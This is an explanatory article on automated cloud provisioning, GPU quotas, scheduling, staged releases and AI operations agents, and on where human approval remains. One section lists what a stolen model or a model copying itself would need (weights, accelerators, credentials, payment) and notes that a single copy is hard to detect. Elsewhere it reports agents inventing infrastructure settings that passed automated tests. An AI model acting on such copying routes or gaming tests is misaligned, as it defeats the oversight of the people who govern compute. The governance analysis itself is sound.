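# Automated cloud provisioning and data-center operations, and what remains of human approval

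## What it takes to run a program in the cloud, and who can refuse

Automated cloud provisioning uses software to obtain computing resources and set them up without a person handling each request. The "cloud" is the large number of computers that companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google keep in data centers and rent out over a network. Software also does much of the daily work inside those data centers, including deciding which machine runs which program, installing new versions and restarting what has failed. AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that can take actions as well as write text, have begun to do some of this work. Some actions still need a person's approval, which companies use to control spending and avoid outages. These approvals also matter for AI policy, because several proposals for controlling AI depend on someone being able to refuse it the hardware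 it runs on.

### From the purchase order to self-service

A small company might need eight GPUs for a day to adapt an AI model to its own documents. GPUs were first designed for computer graphics and are now the best-known kind of accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic that AI models need.

In the early 2000s, a company usually had to own or lease machines to run a comparably heavy job. An engineer filled in a purchase order and a manager signed it. Once the servers arrived, an administrator worked through a ticket to install them and set up access. This could take weeks, and any of these people could say no or ask what the machines were for.

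Amazon offered a different route on August 24, 2006, when it opened its Elastic Compute Cloud, or EC2, to a limited number of testers. Its cloud business, AWS (2006), announced that customers could obtain and start a new server within minutes. In AWS's launch post, *Amazon EC2 Beta*, Jeff Barr described the planning problem this removed: customers had to forecast their needs and pay in advance, and they ended up with idle hardware if they guessed high and an overloaded site if they guessed low. One early user wanted 15 to 20 machines to analyze brain scans, but only for a couple of hours every few weeks. A server cost 10 cents an hour. From the start, each account had a limit of 20 servers, but customers could run more "by special arrangement".

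Five years later the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made self-service part of its definition of the cloud. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) lists five essential characteristics, including the pooling of machines between customers and the metering of use. The first is on-demand self-service, which means that a customer can obtain server time or storage without help, "automatically without requiring human interaction with each service provider".

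That clause concerns only people on the provider's side, according to a later NIST guide, *Evaluation of Cloud Computing Services Based on NIST SP 800-145* (Simmon, 2018). A purchase still counts as self-service if the customer requires its own staff to approve the spending. The provider may also use manual labor behind an automated order form, and a ticket system can qualify if it is fast enough for the customer's needs. The customer therefore cannot tell from a web form alone whether a person looked at the request.

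### Eight GPUs for a day

Today the company can rent what it needs as a single instance (one rented server, virtual or physical). AWS offers an instance with eight Nvidia H100 accelerators, which customers can reserve for short periods through Capacity Blocks. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed that server at $41.528 an hour in US regions in the summer of 2026, or about $997 for 24 hours. Prices change a good deal. A worked example on the same page, dated March 2025, used $31.464 an hour, and in late November 2026 The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus.

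AWS's terms for reserving machine-learning servers leave little to discuss. According to its manual, *Capacity Blocks for ML*, a reservation can start in as little as 30 minutes. The customer pays up front and cannot cancel, and AWS automatically begins shutting the servers down 30 minutes before the reservation ends. One organization may reserve up to 256 instances for a given date, or 2,048 accelerators at eight per instance.

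The control plane is the software that receives such requests and carries them out. According to AWS's *Control planes and data planes*, when a customer launches an instance, the control plane finds a physical machine with room, connects it to the network, prepares storage, generates credentials and applies the rules on who may connect. A scheduler chooses the machine. It is software that decides which workload (a program or set of programs) runs on which machine, and when. The company may run a second scheduler of its own to share the eight GPUs among its employees' jobs.

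The control plane also enforces quotas, which limit how much of a resource one account may hold at once. A launch that would exceed a quota fails, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas*. Capacity Blocks do not count against the quota for servers rented on demand. The main barriers to the company's purchase are the price and whether AWS has a free server to offer.

Nothing in this process requires the customer to be a person. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways to request cloud resources: clicking through a website, typing commands, calling a software library from a program, or writing infrastructure as code, which means describing the desired servers and networks in files that software then carries out. All four end in calls to the same application programming interface (API), the set of commands that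 the cloud accepts from other software. The team also had AI agents try to create virtual machines on Microsoft's cloud. An agent using typed commands succeeded in every trial, in 1.6 steps on average, while one that clicked through the website succeeded in a third of its trials. The agents ran on models of the GPT-4 generation, which are far less capable than current ones.

### Four places where a person can refuse

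Someone could say no to the company's eight-GPU job at four points: when the company opens an account, when it receives capacity or credit, when somebody approves this particular job, and while the job is running.

A provider can refuse customers when they sign up, and rules on customer identity may require it to. But opening an account no longer has to involve a person on either side for more than a moment. Cloudflare (2026), a company that runs websites and programs for its customers, notes that putting software online takes an account, a way to pay and an API token, a secret string that a program presents to prove its right to act. Since April 30, 2026, AI agents have been able to obtain all three from Cloudflare on a user's behalf. Neowin's *AI agents can now provision Cloudflare on behalf of their users* describes a version in which the user only has to accept the terms of service.

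An open account does not guarantee capacity. Providers limit what customers can use through quotas, and banks and finance departments limit what they can spend. Google Cloud says one reason for its quotas is to protect other users from unforeseen spikes in usage. A request can be refused without any person being involved. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Unable to increase GPU quota*, a customer with active billing who expected to spend between $35 and $140 a month reported that an automatic reply had rejected a request for a single GPU.

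People inside the company approve the particular job. A manager might have to agree to the $997, or a colleague might have to read the file that describes the server before any software acts on it. They are more likely than anyone else who could refuse to know what the GPUs are for. AWS sees an order and a payment, and has no routine reason to ask about the documents or the model.

Once the job is running, both the company and AWS can stop it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) observe in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that whoever possesses a chip can generally keep others from using it, most crudely by unplugging it from the network or the power supply, and can easily expel an intruder after detecting the intrusion. A job that needs approval does not start if the manager ignores the request, but a running job that everyone ignores continues until the reservation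 or the money runs out. A company that replaces advance approval with the power to stop jobs later therefore depends on a person or program detecting problems in time.

### What a running copy of an AI model needs

The company's job ends with a model that it will want to use, and using it means starting a copy. The same holds for a thief who has stolen a model, and for a model that tries to start another copy of itself. Any of them needs four things:

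- The weights, which are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that largely determine what it does. They are a file, and a file costs almost nothing to copy. After a developer publishes the weights, or a thief takes them, nobody can reliably call them back.
- Accelerators to run the weights on. Sastry and colleagues put the need of a single copy of a leading model at perhaps a few dozen chips. Thirty-two H100s, or four of the servers above, would have cost about $4,000 a day in the summer of 2026. Developers can also compress models to run on less.
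- Credentials, so that the control plane accepts the request.
- Payment, by the user or by somebody else.

Meeting one of these needs can also meet others. Someone who steals the company's credentials may be able to use its quota and credit without opening an account or owning a payment card. Weights and credentials are information, so they can leak while their owner still has them. But while one user's program occupies an accelerator, no one else can use that capacity.

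### Why computing power is proposed as a lever over AI

The case for governing AI through its hardware starts from this difference. Sastry and colleagues first argue that computing power matters because training with more of it has reliably produced more capable models, and serving a model to millions of users also takes large amounts. The amount used to train notable AI systems had doubled about every six months since 2010. A government or company that can monitor and direct the use of computing power could learn who is building advanced AI, influence which projects go ahead, and enforce rules against reckless ones.

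They then argue that such control is feasible because computing power has four properties that data, algorithms and trained models mostly lack. It is detectable, since a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts and sits in an industrial building that is hard to hide. It is excludable, because users must have the chips or rent them from someone who does. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Its production is also concentrated in a few firms. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of those chips.

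The market shares in the 2024 paper date from 2020 to 2023, but more recent ownership figures also show concentration. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI, Google held the most, mainly in chips of its own design, so counting only Nvidia's GPUs would now miss much of the total.

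Sastry and colleagues raise many of the serious objections to such controls. Monitoring what customers run threatens their privacy and trade secrets. Licenses for large amounts of computing power could shut out competitors and concentrate power. For anyone concerned about AI systems being copied, the most serious problem is that a single copy needs so little hardware that it is extremely difficult to detect. Finding a data center does not reveal which models run inside it. Sastry and colleagues also recommend exempting small-scale computing to protect ordinary users, so the company's eight GPUs would be exempt by design, and a stolen model on a few rented servers might be too.

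Of the four properties, detectability weakens most as the amount of compute shrinks. Excludability remains, because AWS can cut off one server as surely as ten thousand. Whether it would do so depends on whether it has a reason to look at that server, so it matters how often ordinary approval steps change anything.

### When an approval is nominal

An approval step is nominal when it almost never changes the outcome. People usually call a step a "rubber stamp" because they suspect this, but it is more useful to measure how often the step changes the outcome and compare that with how often it should, which is enough to begin with.

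The records of an approval step show how often it changes the outcome. AWS, for instance, tells customers that its support staff may approve, deny or partially approve a request for a larger quota. The change rate is the share of all requests that are denied or only partially approved. How often the step should change the outcome is harder to establish, because that requires a standard outside the step. One way is to have an informed reviewer judge the same requests without knowing the original decisions. The need rate is the share that this reviewer would have refused or altered.

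Suppose the company's manager receives 400 requests in a year, each for one server for one day, and refuses two. The change rate is 0.5%, so the approval is nominal. The manager's own records don't show whether other requests also deserved refusal, so an independent engineer has to check. If the engineer finds that only those two deserved refusal, the manager missed nothing, and the company may reasonably ask whether two refusals justify 400 interruptions. If the engineer finds that 20 deserved refusal, including those two, the need rate is 5% and the manager caught a tenth of the bad requests. At $997 each, the other 18 cost the company about $18,000.

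It is also worth checking that managers refuse the right requests. A manager who refused 20 requests at random would match the need rate exactly but would catch, on average, only one of the 20 bad ones.

Counting approvals and refusals misses two effects. Delay can act as a refusal. AWS warns that a quota increase might take a couple of days, which is too long for a company that needs its GPUs tomorrow. Some employees also never submit a doubtful request because they know a manager will read it. Approval records don't show this deterrent effect, but a company could look for it by temporarily suspending approval in some teams and comparing what employees request with and without the approval step.

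## Tracing a cloud request to find the remaining human decisions

A program's request for a cloud GPU server goes through seven steps, and at the large providers software normally carries out all of them. People influence the outcome mostly in advance, by granting a permission, raising a limit or signing a contract. An investigator can find these decisions by starting with a running server and asking, for each step, what could have stopped the request and who last changed that condition.

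| Step | What the software does | Earlier human decision to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Checks that the key or token is valid | Who issued it |
| Permission check | Checks that its holder may start this kind of server | Who granted the permission |
| Quota check | Compares the account's use with its limit | Who asked for the limit, and who agreed to it |
| Capacity check | Looks for a free machine | Who reserved capacity, if anyone did |
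| Placement | Picks the physical machine | Usually none for a single request |
| Start | Prepares storage and network, then boots the server | Who approved the file or rule behind the request |
| Billing | Meters use and charges the account | Who accepted the price and the payment terms |

Providers may combine or reorder some of these steps internally.

The search starts in the provider's activity log, which records the account or key behind each launch. If a person typed the command, that person decided to launch this particular server. If a program sent it, the search moves to the file or rule the program followed and whoever approved it. The quota history and the contract come next. It helps to record the date of each human decision, what the person could see at the time, and how many launches the decision has covered since, because a manager who agreed to a limit of 200 servers two years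 ago did not decide on each server launched under it.

### From the key to the bill

The first two steps compare the request with permissions that an administrator set up earlier. If the company that wants eight GPUs for a day tried to rent the server on demand from a new account, it would probably pass both steps and then fail the quota check. AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*, in the edition for its European Sovereign Cloud, lists a default quota of 0 for every family of GPU server. A guide from TU Delft ICT Innovation also shows a quota of 0 for one of those families. AWS counts these quotas in virtual processors and says a single eight-GPU server with Nvidia's B200 chips needs 192.

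Google Cloud sets GPU quotas by model and region, and also gives new accounts a worldwide limit. For servers with H200 or B200 chips, it lists quotas only for customers who commit to a contract and for preemptible servers, which Google can take back.

AWS and Google Cloud check capacity separately from quota, so a request within quota can still fail if no server is available. AWS's *Work with Capacity Reservations* suggests trying again later, in another location or with a smaller request. If there is capacity, software places and starts the server. On-demand billing begins only once the server is running, so it cannot stop a first launch. AWS bills by the second, with a one-minute minimum. For prepaid servers, AWS releases the reservation, called a Capacity Block, if the upfront payment has not gone through within 12 hours, according to documentation from Pulumi, which makes an infrastructure-as-code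 tool.

### Who agrees to a larger quota

A customer who fails the quota check can ask for a higher limit, and software often decides that too. At Google Cloud, automated systems evaluate most requests, using criteria that include the resources available and how long the customer has used the service. Google keeps the full criteria secret to prevent manipulation. It passes some requests to human reviewers, who can consider unusual circumstances, and it may ask for payment in advance. Microsoft Azure usually answers within a few minutes and offers a support engineer to customers whose request fails. According to AWS's *Requesting a quota increase*, smaller increases are usually approved automatically, while larger ones go to support staff.

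None of these guides gives the share of requests that a person sees, and AWS does not say what size counts as "smaller". Its guides also differ slightly, since *Service Quotas Automatic Management* describes manually filed requests as going to human review, with no exception for small ones. A request's status is better evidence of whether a person saw it. According to AWS's *request_service_quota_increase*, CASE_OPENED means that the quota system has opened a support case. A request that AWS approved without a case probably had no human reader.

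Customers can also automate requests for higher quotas. On November 25, 2025, AWS (2025) announced that its quota system could raise customers' limits automatically as their use grew. If a customer turns this on, AWS submits a request when use passes 80% of the quota and again at 95%, without opening a support case. Google Cloud's equivalent, which covers GPU quotas among others, typically requests 10% to 20% more each time, so doubling a limit would take four to eight increases. A project needs a history of use before it can turn the feature on, and Google may refuse to raise a quota beyond a certain value.

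A customer's program can also request a quota increase directly. Google Cloud's documentation includes a sample request for 100 H100 GPUs in one region, with a field for a written justification that the program fills in. Google accepts up to 300 such requests per project per day. AWS publishes instructions for an AI assistant that works out how much GPU quota a customer needs and writes the commands to request it. The instructions give a typical approval time of 15 minutes to 48 hours.

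When software both requests and approves quota increases, a quota may no longer limit usage. AWS's *REL01-BP05 Automate quota management* warns of a "growth feedback loop" and tells customers to test such automation carefully. A faulty program might start servers until it nears the limit and triggers a request for a higher one. If software approves the request, the program can start more servers.

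The first GPU quota is harder to get, since the automated systems have little history to go on. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Blocked by Automated GPU Quota Denials on Academic/Research Grant*, a postdoctoral researcher said that every request to go from one GPU to two was instantly refused. Support staff said they could not override the refusals and sent the researcher to the sales team, which had not answered. The researcher guessed that the cause was the educational grant that paid for the account. In another thread, *Request GPU quota for GKE*, a customer who wanted three or four GPUs had waited two weeks with only partial approval. Someone replied that newer accounts go through some vetting and offered to look into the case personally.

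Two forum posts are too few to show how common such refusals are, but they are consistent with the providers' own descriptions of when people get involved. For small requests, a person mostly sees the cases that software has refused, and can approve them. Nobody routinely reviews the cases that software has approved. This helps a provider avoid losing good customers, but it is a poor way to catch a bad customer who meets the automated criteria.

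### When a person allocates the machines

Human decisions are easier to find when customers request many GPUs wired closely together. Under Google Cloud's *Reserve capacity through your account team*, the customer first tells its Google account team what type of machine it wants, how many and for which dates. Google then drafts a reservation, which the customer checks and submits. Google approves it within minutes, raises the quota automatically if necessary, and charges for the capacity whether or not the customer uses it. The step labeled "approval" is therefore close to a formality. If anyone at Google chose between customers, they did so before the draft existed, and an auditor who looked only at the approval record would miss that decision.

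It is less clear whether people review other reservations. Google Cloud's *About future reservation requests* gives a typical review time of five days, and customers who want certain GPU servers have to talk to Google's staff first or expect a refusal. But a wait of several days doesn't prove that a person reviews the request. AWS also takes up to five days to assess most of its future-dated reservations, and it attributes the assessment to "AWS systems". Google also has a much faster route that covers GPU servers, in which customers pick dates from a calendar of available machines. Google Cloud's *About future reservation requests in calendar mode* gives a maximum review time of one minute.

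People also make decisions about contracts and credit. A customer that wants to pay by invoice needs the provider to extend credit, and one that wants a discount or several years of guaranteed capacity usually negotiates with a sales team. Microsoft's *Support escalation guide* lists some technical requests that also need its staff, such as access to restricted regions and changes to limits that the automated tools cannot change. The provider's staff can refuse any of these requests, but they tend to decide only once, after which the customer may launch servers for years.

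A shortage of GPUs can put human judgment back into the process, because a provider that cannot serve everyone has to choose. This is more likely for large clusters, where Google's account teams are involved, than for smaller orders. Google's calendar and AWS's Capacity Blocks both ration scarce servers by date and price, without anyone comparing the customers' purposes. A customer whom one provider refuses can often rent GPUs by the hour through marketplaces such as Vast.ai and RunPod instead. Shortages also end, as the surplus of late November 2026 showed. The company with its eight GPUs would probably notice scarcity as a higher price or a later date. A laboratory that needs thousands of connected GPUs has fewer sellers to choose from, and is much more likely to have to explain itself to one of them.

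### Files and rules that start servers

Inside the customer's organization, people often decide to launch servers by changing a file. With infrastructure as code, an engineer usually edits the file that describes the servers, and a tool such as Terraform compares it with what is running and produces a plan listing everything it would create, change or destroy. A colleague reviews the edit and the plan, and then the tool applies the change. Many teams let software apply a change as soon as the reviewer accepts it, so the review is the last point at which a person can refuse.

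Reviewers need to read the plan as well as the file, because small edits can have large effects. Yang and colleagues give the example of an engineer switching an Azure server from "standard" to "spot", a cheaper kind that the provider can reclaim. The edit changes only one attribute, but Terraform carries it out by destroying the server and building another.

AI agents now write some of these files. TechTarget's *IT orgs cautiously try AI agents for infrastructure as code* reported in May 2026 on several companies in regulated industries that were trying this. At the consulting firm EY, a coding agent could change code fairly freely, but a person reviewed everything before it reached the systems customers use. Heinan Cabouly, an engineer at a medical device company, found that agents repeatedly made up settings that would have passed the standard automated tests. Engineers on Cabouly's team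 now have to explain what each setting does. Models have improved since then, so agents may now make this mistake less often, but a reviewer who relies on passing tests can still miss it.

These reviews also tend to cover only production. The British financial technology company Vega let developers use an AI tool to create cloud resources in a separate test environment before anything moved beyond it. That is a sensible place to experiment, but a GPU costs the same there and can run the same model, so an audit that covers only production will miss some launches.

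Autoscaling separates the approval even further from the launch. An engineer writes a rule that keeps the number of servers between a minimum and a maximum, adding servers when demand rises and removing them when it falls. A program then starts each server without anyone approving it individually.

Suppose a reviewer approves a rule that keeps a group between 2 and 200 servers. If demand never rises, that approval covers two server starts in a 30-day month. If the group grows to 50 servers every day and shrinks back to 2 every night, the approval covers 48 starts a day, or 1,442 in the month including the first two. If the group grows to 200 every day instead, it covers 5,942. The total can be higher still, because the rule limits how many servers run at once, not how often they start. A group that grows to 200 and shrinks back to 2 twice a day starts almost twice as many.

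The reviewer has approved a range of spending. If each server were the company's eight-GPU machine at $41.528 an hour, running two of them all month would cost about $60,000, and running 200 would cost about $6 million. Where the bill falls in that range depends on traffic. The rule permits 200 servers to run all month, so the reviewer should ask whether the company could accept that.

A quota can require a second human decision. Two hundred of AWS's eight-GPU B200 servers, at 192 virtual processors each, would need a quota of 38,400, and a request that large would probably go to a person. DevToCash's *Build an AWS Service Quota Agent* (2026), a blog post with sample code, describes an agent that does this multiplication for every scaling rule and checks the result against the quota. The agent can look up any limit on its own, but it needs approval to request an increase and cannot request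 more than a fixed cap. In this design, a person decides on the quota, which rarely changes, and software handles the thousands of server starts within it.

### Why budget alerts are weak brakes

Most clouds let a customer set a budget and receive an alert when spending passes some share of it. The alert usually comes late because providers first have to record usage and turn it into charges, which can take hours. If the billing data is 12 hours old and the group has been running at its maximum of 200 GPU servers, the company has spent almost $100,000 by the time the alert goes out.

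The alert also doesn't necessarily stop anything. It goes to a person, who may be asleep or assume that a colleague is dealing with it, and the servers keep running in the meantime. A customer can connect the alert to a program that shuts servers down, but the shutdown would still come late and might interrupt work that the company wanted.

Quotas and scaling maximums apply before the next server starts, so they do not depend on billing data. Google Cloud says quotas also protect customers from runaway workloads and unexpected costs. EY also sets its limits in the cloud platform. Christopher Aiken, who works on the firm's tax technology, told TechTarget that EY can tell its coding agent to respect them, but "your instructions only go so far".

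## Scheduling, software releases and cooling that run without asking

Ordinary software scheduled jobs, released new versions of programs and adjusted cooling equipment without a person approving each action long before AI agents did. An AI agent that takes over one of these tasks mostly replaces other software, and removes a human decision only where a person was still making one.

### How a scheduler ranks and places jobs

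A scheduler must choose between jobs when its machines cannot hold all of them. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes how Google's system, Borg, makes that choice. Borg runs everything from Gmail to overnight data processing, often on the same machines.

Google's teams buy quota on Borg, which is the right to use a certain amount of processing power, memory and storage at a certain priority, typically for a period of months. Borg immediately rejects any job that exceeds its owner's quota and queues the rest. The scheduler works through the queue from the highest priority to the lowest, taking turns between users whose jobs have the same priority.

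To place a job, the scheduler looks for machines with enough room, counting space occupied by lower-priority work as available. It then scores these machines, favoring those from which Borg would have to evict little work and those that already hold the files the job needs. Borg also spreads the copies of a program across different power supplies, so that one failure does not stop them all. If the chosen machine is full, Borg kills lower-priority work on it, starting with the lowest priority, and puts that work back in the queue. Engineers call this preemption. To prevent long chains of evictions, Google does not let production jobs, which include most services that users rely on, preempt one another.

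Borg also restarts programs that stop responding. If a whole machine stops answering, Borg restarts its work elsewhere.

A typical controller in Google's Borg system managed about 10,000 machines, and several controllers received more than 10,000 new tasks a minute. If a person spent ten seconds approving each task, keeping up with that rate would take almost 1,700 people working at once. With Borg, Google needed about one engineer for every few tens of thousands of machines.

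Those figures are more than a decade old, but the approach is still in use. Kubernetes, an open-source system that many companies run, also ranks jobs by priority and evicts the less important ones. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes it among the software layers that language models run on.

### Three jobs on one full machine

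Suppose the company with eight GPUs uses Kubernetes to share them among its employees. An administrator has defined two priorities, low for experiments and high for anything that customers use. Two low-priority jobs are using all the machine's GPUs. One is using five to adapt the AI model to the company's documents, and the other is using three to run tests. An employee then submits a high-priority job that answers customers' questions and needs four GPUs.

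Kubernetes' *Pod Priority and Preemption* describes what happens next. The scheduler finds no free GPUs, so it checks whether evicting all the low-priority work would make enough room. It would, but the scheduler evicts only as much as it needs to. Stopping the tests would free three GPUs, one too few, so it stops the adaptation job. By default that job gets 30 seconds to finish what it is doing and exit. The customer service then starts, leaving one GPU idle. The adaptation job needs five GPUs, so it cannot restart while the customer service is running, even if the tests finish.

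If the adaptation job had run for 20 hours without saving its progress, the company would lose 100 GPU-hours, worth about $519 at the price in the first example, without anyone having approved that particular loss.

If the administrator had given all three jobs the same priority, the customer service would have had to wait for the adaptation job to finish. Kubernetes also lets an administrator define a high priority that puts a job at the front of the queue without letting it evict others.

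An auditor should therefore ask who defines the priorities and who may use the high ones. The Kubernetes documentation says a malicious user could submit jobs at the highest priority and push out other users' jobs, unless an administrator restricts who can use it. The scheduler will also exceed the limit a program's owner sets on how many copies may be down at once if it has no other way to make room for higher-priority work.

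At Google, people also influence which jobs run through the supply and price of quota. High-priority quota costs more, and Google sells only as much production quota as its machines can serve. Every user has unlimited quota at the lowest priority, but jobs at that priority may wait indefinitely. During a shortage, the way people have divided up the high-priority quota largely determines whose jobs run.

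### Releasing software in stages

Companies also automate software releases. Under continuous deployment, each code change goes through automated tests and then into use, without anyone approving the release itself. In comments to NIST, AWS (2021) reprinted an article by one of its engineers, Clare Liguori, that follows a change through this process.

As with infrastructure files, the last manual approval is normally a colleague's review before the code joins the main version. Reviewers therefore consider whether the code is correct and whether AWS can release the change safely and undo it easily. Software then builds the program and tries it in several test environments.

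The release proceeds in stages so that a fault reaches few customers at first. The new version starts on a single server, or a similarly small unit, which typically handles at most 10% of the requests in its area. If that goes well, the deployment software updates the other servers there, usually no more than a third at a time. The release begins in a region with little traffic, moves to a busy one, and then covers larger and larger groups of regions.

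Between stages, the software waits and monitors errors, response times and other signs of trouble. It waits at least an hour after updating the first server and at least 12 hours after updating the first region, so a typical change takes four or five business days to reach every region. If an alarm goes off, the software restores the previous version and pages an engineer. The rollback is often under way before the engineer responds.

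Most AWS teams block releases at night and on weekends, when engineers would take longer to respond if something went wrong. An urgent security fix can move through the release stages faster, but only after very experienced engineers have examined it. AWS's *Amazon Builders' Library FAQs* report more than 150 million deployments a year at Amazon, or almost five a second, but don't define a deployment.

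Meta moved away from manual releases within about five years. *Conveyor* (Grubic, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that in early 2018 Meta's engineers released 47% of services by hand. Another 41% used a release tool but still needed a person to check the result, and only 12% were fully automatic. By 2023, 97% of the release pipelines for services that run in containers, a standard way of packaging programs, were fully automatic. The comparison is not exact, because the earlier figures are shares of services and the later one is a share of pipelines. About 44% of all Meta's pipelines delivered machine-learning models, so new versions of AI models were released this way too.

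Grubic and colleagues argue that a company should accept some failed releases and catch them early with automatic tests, instead of adding manual checks to prevent them. At Meta, 5.4% of releases fail, mostly in the early stages and with little or no effect on users. Developers later reverse or patch 0.92% of the releases that finish. A conference summary, @Scale's *Conveyor*, reports more than 100,000 releases a week. At those rates, about 5,400 would fail each week, and developers would reverse or patch roughly 900 of the others.

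Meta's software also cancels many releases before they start. About 14% of the program versions waiting for release contain a known bug in code that they share with other programs, sometimes through more than ten layers of dependencies. A reviewer who read only the latest change would probably miss such a bug. A developer needs to report it only once for the software to find and cancel every affected release. A manual approval that stopped 14% of requests would be much more than a formality, and the same standard can apply to software.

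Waiting for a person has its own risks. A fault that an engineer had already fixed caused an outage at Meta in 2014 because two months had passed without a release. Meta now requires teams to explain such delays. It sends them a ticket when they have not updated a service for 30 or 42 days, depending on its traffic, and brings in their managers after 63 days.

### From cooling advice to cooling control

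Google's cooling system went from human approval to direct control in two years. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended changes to data-center cooling equipment. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out. They said they had learned from the system but that it took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether it could save as much energy without them. Gamble and Gao (2018) announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the system was now controlling the cooling directly at several sites.

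The AI system took readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predicted how different settings would affect energy use. The system discarded options with low-confidence predictions and chose the remaining one predicted to use the least energy within safety limits set by the operators. The data center's own control system checked the instructions against a second set of limits before carrying them out. Operators could switch off the AI at any time and go back to the older, rule-based controls.

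Cooling was 12% more efficient when direct control began, and the gain grew to about 30% over nine months. Google had deliberately kept the limits narrow, which reduced the savings, and planned to widen them as the technology matured. Widening a limit affects every later adjustment, so that decision deserves more scrutiny than any single setting. Gamble and Gao do not report how often operators had rejected the earlier recommendations, so it is hard to tell whether Google lost a useful check when it stopped requiring operators' approval.

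### The AWS outage of October 2025

In scheduling, releases and cooling, people set the goals and limits, software makes each decision within them, and people deal with exceptions. The software could follow its rules in a situation nobody foresaw and do a lot of damage before anyone can step in.

According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)*, the disruption on October 19 and 20, 2025 began in the software that maintains network addresses for DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. One program regularly writes a new plan of addresses, and three copies of a second program work independently to apply the latest plan.

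Late on October 19, one copy was running unusually slowly. It had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it applied the plan to DynamoDB's main address, another copy had installed a much newer one. The slow copy overwrote the new plan with the old. The other copy then ran its routine clean-up of plans that are many versions out of date, which deleted the old plan now in use. This left DynamoDB's main address in the region empty, and other programs could no longer find the database.

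AWS calls the root cause a latent defect in the timing of these steps, although the clean-up did what its designers intended when it deleted an old plan. Another safeguard made things worse the next morning. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, automatically stop using equipment that fails a health check. Some of this equipment was working normally and failed the check only because network settings had not yet reached newly started servers. Engineers had to turn off part of this safeguard to bring the working equipment back into use.

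Human approval probably would not have prevented the outage. The slow copy checked its plan, and the check was correct when it was made. If a person had approved the plan at that moment, the approval would also have been out of date by the time the software acted on it.

The software could not correct the empty address itself, so engineers had to. They found the source of the problem in 50 minutes and restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours, but they had to repair some of their internal tools to do it. Customers could not open support cases during most of that time. The system that manages AWS's physical servers then became overloaded while recovering, and the engineers had no established procedure for that. Servers already running stayed healthy, but customers had trouble starting new ones in the region for about 14 hours. Any company that relies on people to handle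 exceptions needs to check that those people's tools will still work when the automation fails.

Afterwards AWS switched off the address software worldwide until it could fix the defect. It also announced a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. None of the announced changes would require a person to approve individual actions.

Automatic responses also featured in the Microsoft 365 outage of November 12, 2026. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden Windows defect that appeared when planned maintenance, redirected traffic and peak demand coincided, a combination its servers should have handled. As servers stopped responding, the service automatically redistributed traffic. Kerravala's *Six days, six outages* (2026) reports that the failure spread worldwide after safeguards meant to contain regional problems failed.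 The outage lasted almost 24 hours and affected users in 74 countries and territories.

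## Deciding what an AI operations agent may do alone

During the AWS outage of October 2025, engineers had to find the empty database address and restore it themselves. Cloud companies now sell AI agents for this kind of work. These operations agents investigate, change or repair running infrastructure. Unlike a scheduler or deployment program, which follows fixed rules, an operations agent works out its own response to each problem. A company that uses one has to decide in advance what it may do before a person reviews its work.

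### From alert to repair

An alert normally starts the agent. Madhu Balaji of AWS says that the company's agent begins investigating "immediately without human prompting" (quoted in InfoQ, 2026). It reads logs, measurements and recent code changes, tests possible explanations against them and suggests a repair. According to AWS, it also records every reasoning step and action so an engineer can check later how it reached its conclusion.

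Microsoft gives an example of how its Azure SRE Agent works (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running). At 3:47 a.m. a program triggers an alert by using too much memory. The agent finds that memory use has been rising for two hours and is now at 94%. It finds no recent release that could explain the rise, but it does find that a restart fixed a similar problem in January, so it proposes another. Once someone approves, the agent restarts the program, confirms that memory use has fallen to 42% and closes the incident.

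That last check confirms that the symptom is gone, but the cause may remain. A program with a memory leak would pass the check after every restart and run short of memory again a few hours later.

Microsoft contrasts its agent with a script, which takes the same action every time. The agent might restart a program or give it more capacity, depending on the evidence. This makes it more useful than a script but harder to approve in advance, because nobody knows exactly what it will do.

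AWS lists seven example repairs that its agent might recommend, and four of them raise a limit or add capacity. An agent allowed to make such repairs can increase how much computing power a company uses and pays for.

### Five grades of authority

Companies can give an operations agent more or less authority:

| Grade | What the agent does | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Investigates and reports a likely cause | What to do about it |
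| Propose | Describes a specific repair | Whether to make the repair, which they carry out themselves |
| Act after approval | Makes the repair once a person accepts it | Each repair |
| Act within a closed list | Makes listed repairs alone | What goes on the list, and anything outside it |
| Act freely | Makes any repair that its permissions allow | The agent's permissions and goals |

Real products combine these grades. An agent may need approval for some actions but not others, or may need approval even for actions on a closed list. The grade determines whether the agent has to ask before acting, and is separate from its permissions, which determine what it can reach.

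### AWS's agent asks before each change

AWS gave its operations agent more authority within a year. In December 2025, AWS advised customers to give the agent, then called AWS DevOps Agent, read-only permissions. The general release followed in March 2026. On August 25, according to AWS's *What's new*, the agent gained "directed actions", operations that a person explicitly asks it to perform. Read-only actions are on by default, and actions that create or modify resources are off.

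By early December AWS had renamed the product AWS Ops Agent. AWS's *Document history* describes repair plans that customers can run one stage at a time, stop partway or roll back. The agent shows the exact operation, target and undo steps for each change, and AWS says that "nothing runs until you approve". According to AWS's *ApprovalAction*, the agent pauses until it receives a decision marked APPROVED or REJECTED. That decision arrives through an API, so an auditor should check whether a person or another program sent it. AWS's activity log links each approved action to the operator who approved it.

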